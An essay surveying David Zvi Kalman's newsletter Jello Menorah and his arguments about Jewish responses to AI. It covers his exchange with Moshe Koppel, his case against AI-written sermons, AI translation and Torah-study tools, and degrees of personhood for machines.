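# David Zvi Kalman's Newsletter Jello Menorah and Its Writing on AI

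## The newsletter and its argument that Jewish thought is late to AI

Jello Menorah is a free Substack newsletter on religion, technology and art by David Zvi Kalman, a historian of Judaism and technology who now signs as DZ Kalman. His essays on AI discuss machine-written sermons, personhood (the moral or legal standing of a person, which may come in degrees) and what AI companies might learn from religious institutions. The essays build on his complaint, which he has made since 2023, that Jewish thinkers and institutions are responding to AI too slowly and focusing on the smaller questions.

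Kalman is a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research and education centre, where he leads a group on Judaism and AI. He is also a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. For his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, he studied the intersection of Jewish history and the history of technology, and the Berkman Klein Center counts that work among the first sustained studies of the subject. He hosts a podcast, Belief in the Future, and owns Print-O-Craft Press, a small publisher of religious texts with a visual element.

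The newsletter began around 2022. A directory page, Reletter's *Jello Menorah*, listed 84 issues in May 2026, all of them free. That number is a minimum, since the newest post listed was about three months old and Kalman has kept writing, for instance about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, released that month. Reader numbers are not public, and Reletter shows its figure only to paying customers. The counters beside the five newest posts, presumably likes and comments, were all 13 or lower. Three of those posts were about AI. The others were a list of Kalman's favourite things from 2025 and the third part of a series on designing a digital dreidel, the spinning top children play with at Hanukkah.

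The newsletter looks small, and Kalman's arguments have reached more people through magazines, newspapers and podcasts, some of which are not aimed specifically at Jewish audiences. In August 2026, he appeared on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare, to discuss whether AI certification could be modeled on kosher supervision, in which private religious agencies inspect and certify food.

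Kalman's interest in AI predates ChatGPT. In 2021 he published an article in the Jewish newspaper The Forward about computers that write Torah, a word that means the Five Books of Moses and, more broadly, all Jewish religious teaching. In the opening, which appears on his Forward author page, he typed a premise in which the head of Apple asks the Kotzker Rebbe, a Hasidic master, why he should go on believing in God, and had the computer generate the answer ("I am a lamp. I give light to others"). The article was mainly curious about the technology, though it included a warning. By 2023, his writing on the subject was mainly a warning.

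### Printing presses and firearms

Kalman made the case at length in a 2023 essay for Sapir, a Jewish journal of ideas. He starts from the premise that Judaism is supposed to be a moral force in the world. He argues that a moral force cannot choose which problems to address, so it is incoherent for Jews to speak about charity, abortion and immigration while staying silent on AI or gene editing. He also argues that timing matters. Companies release products without settled rules for their use, the public develops its own habits, and anyone who arrives later can only agree or disagree with norms others have set. If leadership depends on speed, he argues, a Judaism that does not speed up will become "morally obsolete".

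To explain why Jewish thought is late to AI, Kalman goes back to the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the printing press and firearms both spread across Europe. Rabbis adopted the press within decades because they worked with texts and saw that it would change how they taught and held authority. They said almost nothing about guns, even though some Jews seem to have been making firearms and trading in weapons by the 1420s. Kalman argues that rabbis responded differently because the press disrupted their power and firearms did not. He sees the same narrowness in later responses to technology. One of the first rabbis to acknowledge the Zeppelin asked whether one could build a sukkah, the booth for the autumn festival, beneath it, and rabbis have discussed a great many inventions only to decide whether Jews may use them on the Sabbath.

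Kalman's account of printing is tidier than the historical record. The historian Jacob J. Schacter, writing in Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia*, collects rabbinic worries about print: errors that could not be withdrawn, ignorant authors, wasted time, and the weakening of learned elites. In 1529, some thirty years after the first press opened in Salonika, the city's rabbis forbade Jews to print anything without permission from six of the rabbis. Rabbis thus used the press quickly but argued about it for a long time. Kalman's contrast still largely holds, because it depends on whether rabbis paid attention, and they plainly did. Schacter draws a calmer lesson, however, that Jews learned to live with print and, outside the strictly Orthodox (Haredi) world, with the internet, and he expects the same of AI.

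The firearms half of the argument is harder to assess because it rests on how little rabbis wrote about firearms, which could have more than one cause. Jewish communities of the period had no armies and little say over anyone else's. Their rabbis may have ignored gunpowder because nobody would have listened to them. This possibility matters for AI because Jews as a community have about as little control over its makers.

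Kalman's remedy in 2023 was a new think tank that would move at the pace of venture capital and bring investors and engineers together with scholars and communal leaders. It would prepare ethical frameworks even for technologies that might never reach the market. He also wanted teachers, principals and parents to set rules locally; a child can live without a phone more easily if nobody in the class has one. The two parts of the plan are in tension, because Kalman himself writes that public morality "can't be sped up" and grows out of years of trial and error. A fast think tank could give local leaders better ideas to try, but it would not shorten that trial and error.

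### The exchange with Moshe Koppel

Moshe Koppel has much more faith in the resources Judaism already has. Koppel is a computer scientist and Talmud scholar who directs DICTA, an Israeli nonprofit lab that builds AI tools for Jewish texts. In March 2024 he published a long essay on AI and Judaism in Mosaic, a magazine of Jewish thought. The technology it discusses is the large language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that is trained on vast amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly generating the next word and adding it to the text so far. Koppel tells readers not to let "sci-fi nerds" with stories of human extinction dominate the discussion. He worries more that people will lose the work that gives their lives purpose, withdraw into artificial friendships, and hand their moral choices to a machine.

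Koppel offers the beit midrash, the study hall where adults read classical texts in pairs, as an answer to the loss of purpose. In some communities, adults study there almost full time. Critics have long accused these study halls of encouraging idleness, but Koppel suggests they may have been ahead of their time. For isolation, he proposes the Sabbath, when observant Jews put their devices away for twenty-five hours and spend time with family, neighbours and books.

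Koppel acknowledges that AI could deprive the Sabbath of its distinct character. A driverless car programmed on Friday could collect its owner on Saturday without anyone performing a forbidden act, and if every appliance worked like this, the Sabbath would be indistinguishable from any other day. Koppel's confidence that halakhah, Jewish religious law, can cope rests largely on a 2013 ruling by Rabbi Asher Weiss about two smaller cases. Weiss forbids a trick light switch that works by removing an obstacle to another trigger, because the result is still inevitable and immediate. He allows people to walk down a street where sensors will react to them, because they cause the effect indirectly and unintentionally. Allowing the switch would have made the Sabbath prohibitions meaningless, while forbidding people to trigger the sensors would eventually have kept them at home. Weiss argues in technical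 terms, but Koppel takes the ruling as a sign that leading authorities know how their decisions will affect the Sabbath. He thinks that rival rulings compete over time and the best adapted survive.

Kalman replied the same month in *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024). He grants Koppel's important point that a community that sets its own rules may be the best-placed regulator, since individuals find it hard to resist technology alone, companies would have to act against their own profits, and governments are slow. But he thinks the Sabbath is an unusually favorable example. Over the last century, rabbis have handled new technology quite differently in Sabbath law and in the dietary laws. Kalman says this is probably because Jews broadly agree on what the Sabbath is for but not on what keeping kosher is for. They have no agreement about AI either, so clever rulings can hide the moral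 question as easily as they answer it. He wants leaders to start with basic moral attitudes and then derive the rules. He proposes that Jews reject any talk of AI as a god and think of it as a child, towards which its makers have a long duty of care.

Kalman's second objection is about scale. Rabbis answer questions from people who consult them, and the heads of large technology companies don't. Kalman imagines a rabbi ruling on whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings to a language model so that the grandchildren can "speak" with it. He fears that the same rabbi will never consider whether anyone should be selling such a product.

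Koppel closed the exchange in April with *Will Jewish Tradition Adapt to AI?* (2024). He conceded to another respondent, the legal scholar Chaim Saiman, that the Sabbath might be an outlier and that Jews would lack similar clarity in areas such as the dietary laws. Kalman had made a similar point. But Koppel still held that Jews have to start from established rules and let moral attitudes emerge from them. Those who start from selected bits of folklore, he argued, will produce "generic bromides" and speak merely as Westerners or as members of a political camp.

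Kalman and Koppel disagree about method, and each has found a weakness in the other's position. Kalman asserts that the image of AI as a child connects easily to Jewish sources on parents and children, but he does not show that those sources lead to it, and a secular humanist could adopt the image unchanged. Koppel's process needs borderline cases, competing rulings and enough time to see which rulings last. By September 2025 he seemed less sure there would be enough time. On a panel that the Orthodox Union's magazine printed in spring 2026 as *Is AI the Printing Press of the Twenty-First Century?*, he said that societies would need new norms for dealing with AI and that he did not think they would develop them soon enough. He was talking about social norms in general, and he still recommended the Sabbath, the Jewish habit of argument and full-time study much as before. Even so, his remark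 implies that Jewish tradition may protect its own members while the norms around them fail, whereas Kalman had been asking about everyone else.

### The Gaza war as an explanation

In a 2025 newsletter post titled "AI Ethics Is Another Casualty of the Gaza War", Kalman named the war as one cause of the delay. Around January 2026, he recalled having written a few months earlier that the Jewish response to AI lagged behind those of other religious communities, and he said the war was "perhaps" a reason. He gave the same explanation at greater length on October 3, 2025, in a podcast conversation with Yehuda Kurtzer, the president of the Hartman Institute, published by the institute as *Staying Human in the Age of AI* (2025).

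Kalman said there that Mormons, Muslims, Protestants and Catholics were taking AI seriously "at a kind of organizational level", while the Jewish conversation felt "a little bit behind". The war, its fallout and antisemitism had occupied the people who might have led that conversation. Jews had done some work on AI, but much of it concerned tools for Jewish education. This worried him because people who use a tool as its makers intend find it harder to notice what is wrong with it. He thought Jewish leaders had made that mistake with social media.

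Kalman's comparison is an informed observer's impression, and he offered no count of statements, staff or budgets. It does have some support. The Southern Baptist Convention, for example, issued a set of AI principles that The Times of Israel's *AI and the Baptists* describes as the first from any religious denomination. But the Baptists have a commission for ethical and public questions, while American Jews have no single body that could speak for them in the same way, so some of the lag would probably exist in peacetime. Kalman's earlier Sapir essay also suggests this, because in it he already complains, without mentioning the war, that Israel, antisemitism, education and Jewish continuity crowd out everything else. The war can explain why a bad situation got worse after October 2023, but not why Jewish leaders neglected social media for most of two decades.

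In the conversation, Kalman asked religious institutions to move faster. He said ethicists should work at least as fast as technology companies, which he considers possible because people imagined most of these inventions decades before anyone built them. He wanted institutions to publish imperfect guidance early, revise it as they see how people respond, and describe the future they want as vividly as the companies describe theirs.

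Kurtzer was doubtful. He pointed out that governments built and used the atomic bomb whatever ethicists thought of it, and that the ethicists he knew at social media companies were mostly gone. He asked whether anyone could restrain AI against the pressure of the market. "Not really," Kalman answered. He sees little room to change a technology once it is on sale, and would now put more effort into gene editing and computer glasses, which most people do not yet have. This candid answer is awkward for his argument, because if being late means having lost most of one's influence, the next technology is the urgent one, and he needs another reason to keep hurrying over AI.

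He had supplied some of that support in a 2025 opinion piece for J. The Jewish News of Northern California. Kalman argues that the power current tools give to abusers is reason enough to act, so readers need not settle whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) threatens human survival. He tells them not to expect Jewish thought to sway AI development directly, but says that Jewish communities are places where adults and children can work out together what sort of society they want. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on the values and intentions people want it to have. Kalman borrows the word and proposes "human alignment", in which people first decide what those values are. This is a much smaller claim than the one he made in 2023, that Jews could change the world if they were fast, and it is easier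 to defend.

### How Jewish writers received the argument

The most sympathetic response to the complaint came from the journalist Dan Friedman, in a 2025 series on Judaism and AI for J. The Jewish News of Northern California. He called Kalman "a lonely voice" from the years before ChatGPT and described Jello Menorah as one of the only places to follow news of Jewish AI. In a later reflection on the series, *Put on Your Own Mask First*, Friedman found the organized Jewish intellectual world "surprisingly quiet" on the subject and directed readers to a Jello Menorah post on how AI research tools will change Jewish law. However, Kalman was one of Friedman's main sources, and the article closes with Kalman's sentence about moral obsolescence, so Friedman's support is not wholly independent.

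Max Hollander, a Jewish educator, discusses the Gaza war post in *Ameilut in the Age of AI*, an essay for the online journal The Lehrhaus. *Ameilut* means toil, and Hollander asks what will become of the religious duty to toil over Torah once a machine can answer any question instantly. One traditional reply appeals to *Torah lishmah*, Torah study for its own sake. Another draws on a story in which the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century scholar, refuses secrets of the Torah from angels because he wants to learn only through effort. Hollander takes the story to imply that Jews should also refuse technological shortcuts, and he agrees that some limits on AI are necessary. He credits Kalman and the futurist Sinead Bovell with arguing persuasively that people should think hard about using these technologies safely.

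Hollander then looks for a way forward without rejecting AI. If information takes no effort to get, he suggests, students can still toil physically, by walking to the shelf and reading aloud. They can also toil at honest self-examination and at *hiddush*, the new insight that only a particular person could have had. In support of physical toil, he cites Rabbi Israel Isserlein, who disapproved of rich students using a revolving book stand because a student who has to get up and look for a book will remember what was in it. None of this contradicts Kalman, who has not called for Jews to reject AI. But Hollander is writing about how Jews should study, which is the kind of internal question that rabbis have always addressed, according to Kalman's account of the printing press.

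### Lateness in 2026

Taken literally, the charge that Jews were slow to respond to AI was wrong from the start. The Skverer Hasidim of New York banned AI outright in early 2023, and that June, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis signed a public ban on chatbots. Haredi opposition has lasted, and Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, presents Haredi rabbis as allies of the secular left in seeing AI as a threat to the whole social fabric. Kalman told J. that he would like someone to make "a normative statement about how AI should and should not be used", and a ban is such a statement. Friedman thought the Skverer edict "hardly a nuanced exploration", which is fair. The complaint must therefore mean, more narrowly, that Jews outside the Haredi world had produced little reasoned guidance, and little addressed to anyone but Jews.

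Institutions outside that world have since taken up AI. Yeshiva University published a digital collection of articles on Judaism and AI in 2024, and Clal, a Jewish nonprofit that supports communities and education, opened a think tank on Jewish thought and education for the digital age in January 2025. The Orthodox Union released an app in March 2026 that uses AI to help people study Torah. In June, Rabbi Zohar Atkins launched Yochai, an AI study partner, as Gross (2026) reported in the trade publication eJewishPhilanthropy. Jewish guests, including Kalman, also attended meetings with AI companies that spring. Several of these projects use AI for teaching and study, which is where Kalman had said Jewish attention was already going, so they are weak evidence against his argument. The collection and the think tank are stronger evidence. The think tank resembles what he had asked for in Sapir,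 though it is modest in scale and focuses on classrooms.

Responsibility for the subject was still unsettled in June, when Sara Wolkenfeld said in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) that it was "not clear whose job it is to think about this". Wolkenfeld herself seems an obvious candidate, since she is the chief learning officer of Sefaria, a nonprofit online library of Jewish texts that uses AI for some translations. Zvika Krieger, a Berkeley rabbi who used to work at Facebook, said that most Jewish leaders knew too little about AI for the discussions to get far. The article found people talking about AI throughout Jewish life, including at Sabbath tables and on campuses, but nothing with the reach of the pope's encyclical.

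By then Kalman had begun to see an advantage in Judaism's lack of a centre. In *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), he wrote that its "smallness and decentralization" leave room for many small experiments with AI theology and policy. This fits the local half of his 2023 plan better than it fits the think tank. It also weakens the comparison with Catholics and Baptists, since a few hundred congregational experiments would never appear as an official statement.

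In November 2026 Hollander returned to the subject with a different complaint. Jewish interest in AI had grown over the past year, he wrote in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (2026), but the many classes and sermons on it dwelt on philosophical questions such as what it means to be human. He wanted Jews to work out what it would take to protect humanity, and to campaign for it. Koppel had dismissed the danger to humanity in 2024, believing that Kalman and the other respondents agreed with him. In his reply to Koppel, Kalman had asked for the fundamental questions to come before the practical ones, but he had also warned that good questions can be more satisfying than hard answers.

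## AI-written sermons and Torah study by machine

Kalman's plainest rule for AI is that rabbis should not let it write their sermons. He suggested the rule in his October 2025 conversation with Kurtzer, published by the Shalom Hartman Institute, and devoted a newsletter post to it in early 2026, "AI writes a good sermon. Don't let it write yours". My Jewish Learning published a revised version as *Don't Let AI Write Your Sermons*. Kalman accepts rabbis using AI for research, but he told Kurtzer that a human should write every word the congregation hears.

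Kalman thinks AI sermons were good even before ChatGPT, and models have since absorbed the huge amount of Jewish writing that Jews have put online over four decades. Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman draws much the same line for the opposite reason. He directs Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with science and Judaism that Kalman advises. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means*, Mitelman said that anyone who reads out an AI-written talk verbatim will give a bad one, but that using AI for research can make a talk quicker to prepare and more accurate. Unlike Kalman's objection, Mitelman's will weaken as models improve.

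### Kalman's three reasons

Kalman spent a year watching religious denominations draft AI policies and found that they often produced elegant language but balked at telling anyone what to do differently. AI seems inevitable, so a rule against it feels futile, and religious leaders already worry about looking out of touch. But Kalman argues that there is nothing religious about a policy that never requires people to act against their economic interest. He would start with a rule against AI-written sermons because it is easy to understand, requires little sacrifice and is highly visible, and leaders who cannot manage it are unlikely to manage a harder one.

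This argument shows that a policy should require some sacrifice, but not that rabbis should make that sacrifice in their sermons. Banning AI from the synagogue newsletter would also mean giving up time. The rule is also less visible than Kalman suggests, because a congregation cannot see that a rabbi has not used AI, and he admits that enforcement may be difficult. Jewish News' *Is your rabbi’s sermon written by AI?* describes a rabbi who stopped halfway through a sermon and told the congregation that AI had written everything so far, and suggests that most rabbis would not be so open.

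Kalman's second reason is that people want the synagogue to be free of machines. They are surrounded by easily produced AI text, and they come to services mainly to connect with God and other people. They prefer to attend in person, and many Jews limit their use of electronics on the Sabbath, so the synagogue already has little AI in it. If the rabbi also wrote the sermon without AI, people could think of the synagogue as a place only for humans.

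His last reason concerns skill. Today's rabbis learned to write before AI was available, so they can hand their sermons over to it and assume they could go back to writing them at any time. Kalman thinks they are wrong, because once AI sermons are normal, people will stop learning to write them. In his conversation with Kurtzer, he compared this to addiction. Early on, an addict has both the drug and a healthy body, but the drug then wears the body down. Kalman offers no evidence about preachers, but people generally get worse at things they stop practising.

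Kalman uses the Torah scroll to show that an outdated method can gain meaning. The scroll was once just a very large book. It began to stand out when other books became codices, with pages bound along one edge, and stood out more when print replaced handwriting. It is now one of Judaism's best-known symbols. Trained scribes still write each scroll by hand, and hardly any Jewish leader would abolish scrolls to save money. Kalman expects people to value human sermons in the same way, even if a machine could produce one faster and possibly better.

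The Torah scroll shows that a community can keep a slow method alive for centuries, but it survived under a binding rule. Jewish law requires a handwritten scroll for the public reading of the Torah, so communities had to keep paying scribes whether or not they found the scroll moving. No law requires a rabbi to write an original sermon, and Kalman can only recommend such a rule. Scroll writing also survived among a small number of specialists, whereas Kalman wants congregational rabbis everywhere to keep writing sermons.

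### What the surveys asked

To support his claim about what people want, Kalman writes that a large majority of Americans do not think AI should advise people about "faith in God". That matches a question in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in ten areas. For "advising people about their faith in God", 73% chose no role, the highest share for any of the ten areas, while about 11% chose a big or small role and the rest were unsure. By comparison, 66% chose no role for AI in judging whether two people could fall in love.

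Pew's survey is good evidence that Americans do not want a chatbot as a spiritual adviser, but weak evidence about sermons, because its question was about AI giving the advice. A rabbi who uses an AI draft still chooses what to say and has to answer for it.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant. In September 2025 Lifeway asked 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly whether they would accept their pastor getting help from AI in preparing sermons. 44% saw nothing wrong with it, 43% disagreed and 13% were unsure. This does not refute Kalman, because help with preparation could mean research, which he allows, or writing, which he does not. But it suggests that he cannot apply Pew's 73% to sermons. Lifeway also found that 54% of churchgoers aged 30 to 49 saw nothing wrong with such help, against 38% of those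 aged 65 and over. A rabbi therefore has some reason to fear that a ban would look out of touch to younger families, though neither survey reports what Jews think.

Barna, a firm that studies American Christianity, found in *New Research* that 24% of pastors write or edit sermons with AI's help. Barna describes this as nearly double the 2024 level, but that earlier figure, 12%, is the share who said they were comfortable doing so, not the share who did. According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, Christians say they trust AI with spiritual growth, yet large majorities worry that it will misinterpret scripture or undermine spiritual leaders.

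Pew's survey fits Kalman's argument about skill better. Just over half of the adults surveyed were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. This doesn't prove that the harm is happening, but it suggests that a congregation would understand a rabbi who gave that concern as the reason for writing without AI.

### Objections from other rabbis and from Kurtzer

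Kurtzer largely agreed with Kalman about sermons. He had never used AI to write anything, and he thought congregants cared more about who was speaking than about how well the sermon summed up an issue. But he pointed out that AI narrows the gap between great writers and good ones, so there is an egalitarian case for it. Kalman replied that communities should discuss each use separately and decide what they value in it. Kurtzer also imagined a well-intentioned rabbi who uses AI to make time to visit more sick people.

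Kalman acknowledges in his essay that working on a sermon takes time away from congregants, but he never weighs one against the other. He calls the sacrifice minor, though some of it falls on the hospital patient whom the rabbi has no time to visit.

In a blog post for The Times of Israel, Rabbi Ben Newman defends clergy who draft with AI against the charge of plagiarism, provided they make the text their own. Kalman does not make that charge. Newman argues that language models learn patterns and generate new wording, and do not store passages to reproduce on demand. That is broadly right, but models can also repeat memorised text, especially text that appears often in their training data, such as scripture and liturgy.

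Newman's condition challenges Kalman more than his account of the technology does. A rabbi who reworks an AI draft until it expresses what she believes gives her congregation much of the human contact Kalman wants, though she practises less of the craft. A rabbi who reads out someone else's sermon from a printed collection, as preachers did long before AI, follows the letter of Kalman's rule because a human wrote the sermon, even though none of the words are the rabbi's own.

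Kalman's three reasons do not include honesty. In *Can AI replace rabbis*, Rabbi Jason Miller is happy for ChatGPT to help organise a sermon, but he reminds readers of *geneivat da'at*, the prohibition in Jewish law on deceiving people. A rabbi could meet this concern by telling the congregation how the sermon was written. Kalman's stricter rule would also stop the rabbis who announce at the end of a sermon that ChatGPT wrote all of it.

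Using AI for research, which Kalman permits, also carries risks. Rabbi Yitzi Genack of Pittsburgh told Jewish Action that he once asked AI for a source sheet for a class. The sheet included a paragraph attributed to *Iggerot Moshe*, the collected rulings of Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, with an exact citation. Genack checked the book and found that the passage did not exist. He still uses AI regularly for other tasks, but never to prepare sermons or talks on Torah.

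Allowing AI to do research also fits poorly with Kalman's account of why sermons are worth the effort. He expects people to cherish frustrations such as finding the right words, deciding what to say and "discovering the most interesting source material". The last of these is research, so a rabbi who leaves it to a model stops practising part of the skill that Kalman wants to preserve.

A June 2026 article in Jewish Insider presented AI sermons as one of several "theological, almost halachic" questions. It reported that Kalman argued strongly against them and quoted him saying that people in religious communities would like at least one space free of machines. It did not mention his arguments about policy and skill, or that he allows the use of AI for research. Readers therefore saw his position through his claim about what people want, for which the survey evidence is indirect.

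### Machine-written Torah in 2021

Kalman has been friendlier to AI in study, and he has been interested in it for longer. For *Computers can write Torah now*, a 2021 article in The Forward, he experimented with GPT-3, an OpenAI model then open only to a small group of testers. It generated a scene in which Harry Potter says kaddish, the mourner's prayer, for Sirius Black, and a *Star Trek* poem in the style of the Israeli poet Yehuda Amichai. It also generated rabbinic arguments for the equality of women and for a wall to keep out immigrants. Kalman ran the model about a dozen times for each argument and picked versions that cited real biblical verses, because it often made verses up. The results, which he called "semi-driverless Torah", therefore show what GPT-3 could do when a learned editor discarded its failures.

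Kalman was troubled by how well the model imitated sacred style. People who study Jewish texts seldom ask where a midrash (a rabbinic interpretation of scripture, often a story) came from. They have been able to rely on its style because writing a convincing midrash has always taken long familiarity with the tradition. Once a machine can write one, the style is no longer evidence of that familiarity. Kalman saw that rejecting machine-written Torah would not solve this, since readers still could not tell from the style alone whether a machine had written a text.

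Kalman suggested remembering that everything in AI output is remixed human writing. He had begun to use generated text in his classes, including a passable but bland paragraph on what Judaism can contribute to the ethics of technology, which he treated as a generic answer that students had to improve on. He also predicted that people would soon hear a computer-assisted sermon, but he did not then propose a rule against it.

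The article contains an argument for human sermons that is arguably stronger than the three Kalman gave later. He contrasts machine output with *Dirshuni*, an anthology of feminist midrash whose writers meant what they wrote and saw it as sacred work. A sermon depends on the same sincerity, because the congregation wants to know what this rabbi thinks about this week's reading. That would be a reason to object to an unedited AI sermon even if no skill were at risk and no survey had found opposition, but it would not rule out Newman's heavily reworked draft.

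### The Kli Yakar translation

According to Reletter's list, the sermon post came directly after two posts on AI and study. Kalman opened "Here come the Jewish AI Avatars" with a picture of a "CyberBuber" and joked that the philosopher Martin Buber would not have approved. In "The Best Case Scenario for AI Torah" he interrupted a series on Jewish learning apps to ask what people could look forward to if things go right. He is similarly open in the sermon essay, where he says nobody yet knows where AI can add real value to Jewish education and welcomes the experiments.

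One of the experiments he mentions there is Sefaria's translation of the Kli Yakar, Rabbi Shlomo Ephraim of Luntschitz's early seventeenth-century Hebrew commentary on the Torah. Sefaria released it in February 2026 as the first comprehensive English version. eJewishPhilanthropy reported that Claude 3.7, a model Anthropic released in 2025, translated the Hebrew, and that Rabbi Francis Nataf, Sefaria's translation and research specialist, then checked the result line by line. The work took about six months instead of the eighteen a person would have needed.

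The eighteen months are an estimate, and saving time doesn't show that the translation is good. Kalman writes that Claude generated 98% of the translation. If he means the final wording, Nataf changed about one word in fifty, but those changes could matter a great deal, since one missing "not" can reverse a ruling. Sefaria is now investing in automated checking, in which one AI program translates and a second reports likely errors for a person to correct.

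Kalman's argument about skill applies here as much as it does to sermons. Nataf can check Claude's work because he can read a difficult Hebrew commentary himself. If AI drafts become the norm, fewer people will get the practice they need to check them well, and automated checkers could reduce that practice further. But English readers had waited about four centuries for this book, and they gain much more from it than a congregation that already has a rabbi gains from an AI sermon.

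A better reason to treat the two differently is that a translation conveys someone else's thought. Claude can help readers of the Kli Yakar understand what Luntschitz meant, but congregants want to know what their rabbi thinks, and a machine that supplies the thoughts makes that harder. By this reasoning, some study tools have the same problem as the AI sermon. Aish, a Jewish educational organisation, offers an "AI rabbi" modeled on one of its real rabbis, Daniel Rowe. When asked what Maimonides would have thought of stem-cell research, the AI rabbi replied that he would probably have permitted it if it saved lives. Michael Kellman, Sefaria's chief product officer, recoiled from a similar "Maimonides bot" because Sefaria's mission is to give people a real experience of the texts.

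Some Haredi rabbis object to AI well beyond its use in sermons. The Forward's *The one Jewish value everyone should hold dear* discusses a communal fast they declared over AI, and quotes the example of someone who gets a talk for the family's Sabbath meal at the push of a button. The concern is that the speaker has skipped the toil of learning, even though nobody at the table is paying for a professional sermon. On this view, Kalman draws his line too late in the process, because preparing a sermon is also a way of studying, and a rabbi who leaves the research to AI has already skipped some of that study.

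### Study for its own sake

Kalman wrote an article about Torah lishmah for HaYidion, a journal for Jewish day schools, and the idea is also central to Koppel's thinking about AI. Koppel's lab, DICTA, built a tool that used a language model and a digital library to answer questions of Jewish law. Rabbis were annoyed that the tool gave rulings, and they asked for sources instead. Ordinary users went straight to the answer and skipped the study.

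In *Post 9*, Koppel responds with three rules for any AI tool for Torah. Every claim must rest on an authoritative source that the user can look up. The tool must present the full range of opinion within the library the user has chosen, such as Sephardi or Chabad works. It should give a conclusion only if the user asks for one, and only after laying out the sources. He argues that reasoning done for its own sake "isn't offloadable", because its value lies in doing it. He thinks this protects people from losing their ability to reason and, as he had argued in Mosaic, from losing their sense of purpose.

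Koppel is right that a machine cannot study for someone, any more than it can exercise for them. But people can stop studying, and his own users did as soon as they had a tool that gave them answers. His third rule is meant to prevent this, but it works only if users don't just ask for the conclusion each time.

The Orthodox Union's study app had the same problem. Jewish Insider reported that Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, criticised the app in a talk there, saying that AI should not resolve rabbinic debates. He acknowledged that the Orthodox Union tells people not to rely on it for practical halakhah, but wondered what purpose it then had. Torah lishmah, or study for its own sake, is an obvious answer, since Jews study a great deal of law that they will never apply. But that defence works only if the app leads people into the debate rather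 than settling it for them, because working through the debate is the only worthwhile part for someone with no practical question.

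## Personhood, work and the purpose of technology

Kalman wants to keep machines out of the sermon, but in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* he argues that Jews should seriously consider granting some level of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the essay on September 6, 2024. Sinai and Synapses carries the opening and directs readers to the institute for the rest.

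Kalman was looking for points on which religions disagree about AI. Everybody opposes using AI to exploit the vulnerable, so a denomination that says only this attracts no opposition or attention. Personhood is his main example of a disagreement.

### A gradient of humanity

Kalman starts from the verse in Genesis that says God created human beings in his own image. Christians and Jews have both turned to it for reassurance as AI takes on tasks that seemed to set people apart. According to Kalman, the Southern Baptist Convention takes the verse to place biological humans, including embryos, above everything else. On that reading, no machine can be a person, however humanlike it becomes. Pope Leo's encyclical reaches the same conclusion. In Kalman's understanding, Jewish thought also gives biological humans infinite value, but it ties that value partly to what people perceive as human and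 allows degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He thinks this approach lies behind Judaism's complex position on abortion. A machine that acts like a person would be another borderline case.

A chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, *Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024), makes the more general claim that Jewish historical sources tend to separate human value from human uniqueness. On that view, people can give a machine some standing without losing any value themselves, whereas each new AI ability would make them matter less if their value depended on being unique. Kalman goes further and thinks that refusing to give machines any standing endangers people, because they will think less of a human skill once they see it as "only" what an AI can do. A machine's humanlike ability, he writes, "should raise up the AI, not diminish the human". He gives no evidence for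 his prediction that people will come to devalue human skills in this way.

For sources, Kalman told J. to look at golems (humanlike beings made by mystical means), angels and demons, all of which Jewish thinkers have placed somewhere on a "human gradient". He cited a 2003 essay on how Jewish law defines a human being and said no single criterion settles the matter.

Mois Navon, a postdoctoral fellow at Bar-Ilan University, reads what is almost certainly the same essay, by John Loike and Moshe Tendler, in the opposite way. The essay lists three marks of a human: being born of or formed within a human, showing moral intelligence, and being able to have children with a human. It suggests that any one of these may be enough. Kalman sees a blurred boundary here, but Navon's *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025) argues that each mark counts only because it is a sign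 of a human soul, or in modern terms, human-level consciousness.

They would also disagree about the Talmud's best-known story of an artificial man. Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Zeira seems to judge by behaviour, and a current language model would have passed his test. Navon argues that killing a person who cannot speak is still murder, so silence alone could not have justified what Zeira did. He suggests that Zeira could sense whether the creature had the potential for speech, or already knew that his friends had made it. Navon's point about murder is a good one, but no such sense appears in the story, which can support either reading.

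Navon's view could be more generous to machines than Kalman's. Jewish law requires stringency when someone is unsure whether an act would break a biblical prohibition, so Navon would have people treat an AI as a full person once there is reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. Until then he would withhold personhood, because he fears people will retreat into one-sided relationships with machines or even sacrifice humans for them. He would still have people treat mindless but humanlike AI with consideration, for the sake of their own character.

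Kalman himself raises the most serious objection to his view, which is that if human value depends partly on perception, people could use the idea to dehumanize those with disabilities. He answers that the Jewish approach is a hybrid in which biology and behaviour both count, but admits that nobody has worked it out in detail. The Southern Baptists avoid this problem because their 2023 resolution, as quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023), bases human worth on a status that God grants and criticises ideas of humanity rooted "merely in human capabilities".

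The hybrid view would protect disabled people if biology alone guaranteed full value and behaviour mattered only for non-humans. But an embryo is biologically human, so Kalman could then no longer use degrees of personhood to explain the Jewish position on abortion. He still has to say when biology is enough.

### Borrowed clothes

A company can also design a convincing appearance. It can train a model to speak of its fears or to deny having any, and it has a commercial reason to make a companion app seem as human as possible. If people grant personhood to machines that present themselves as people, the manufacturer has considerable influence over which of its products qualify.

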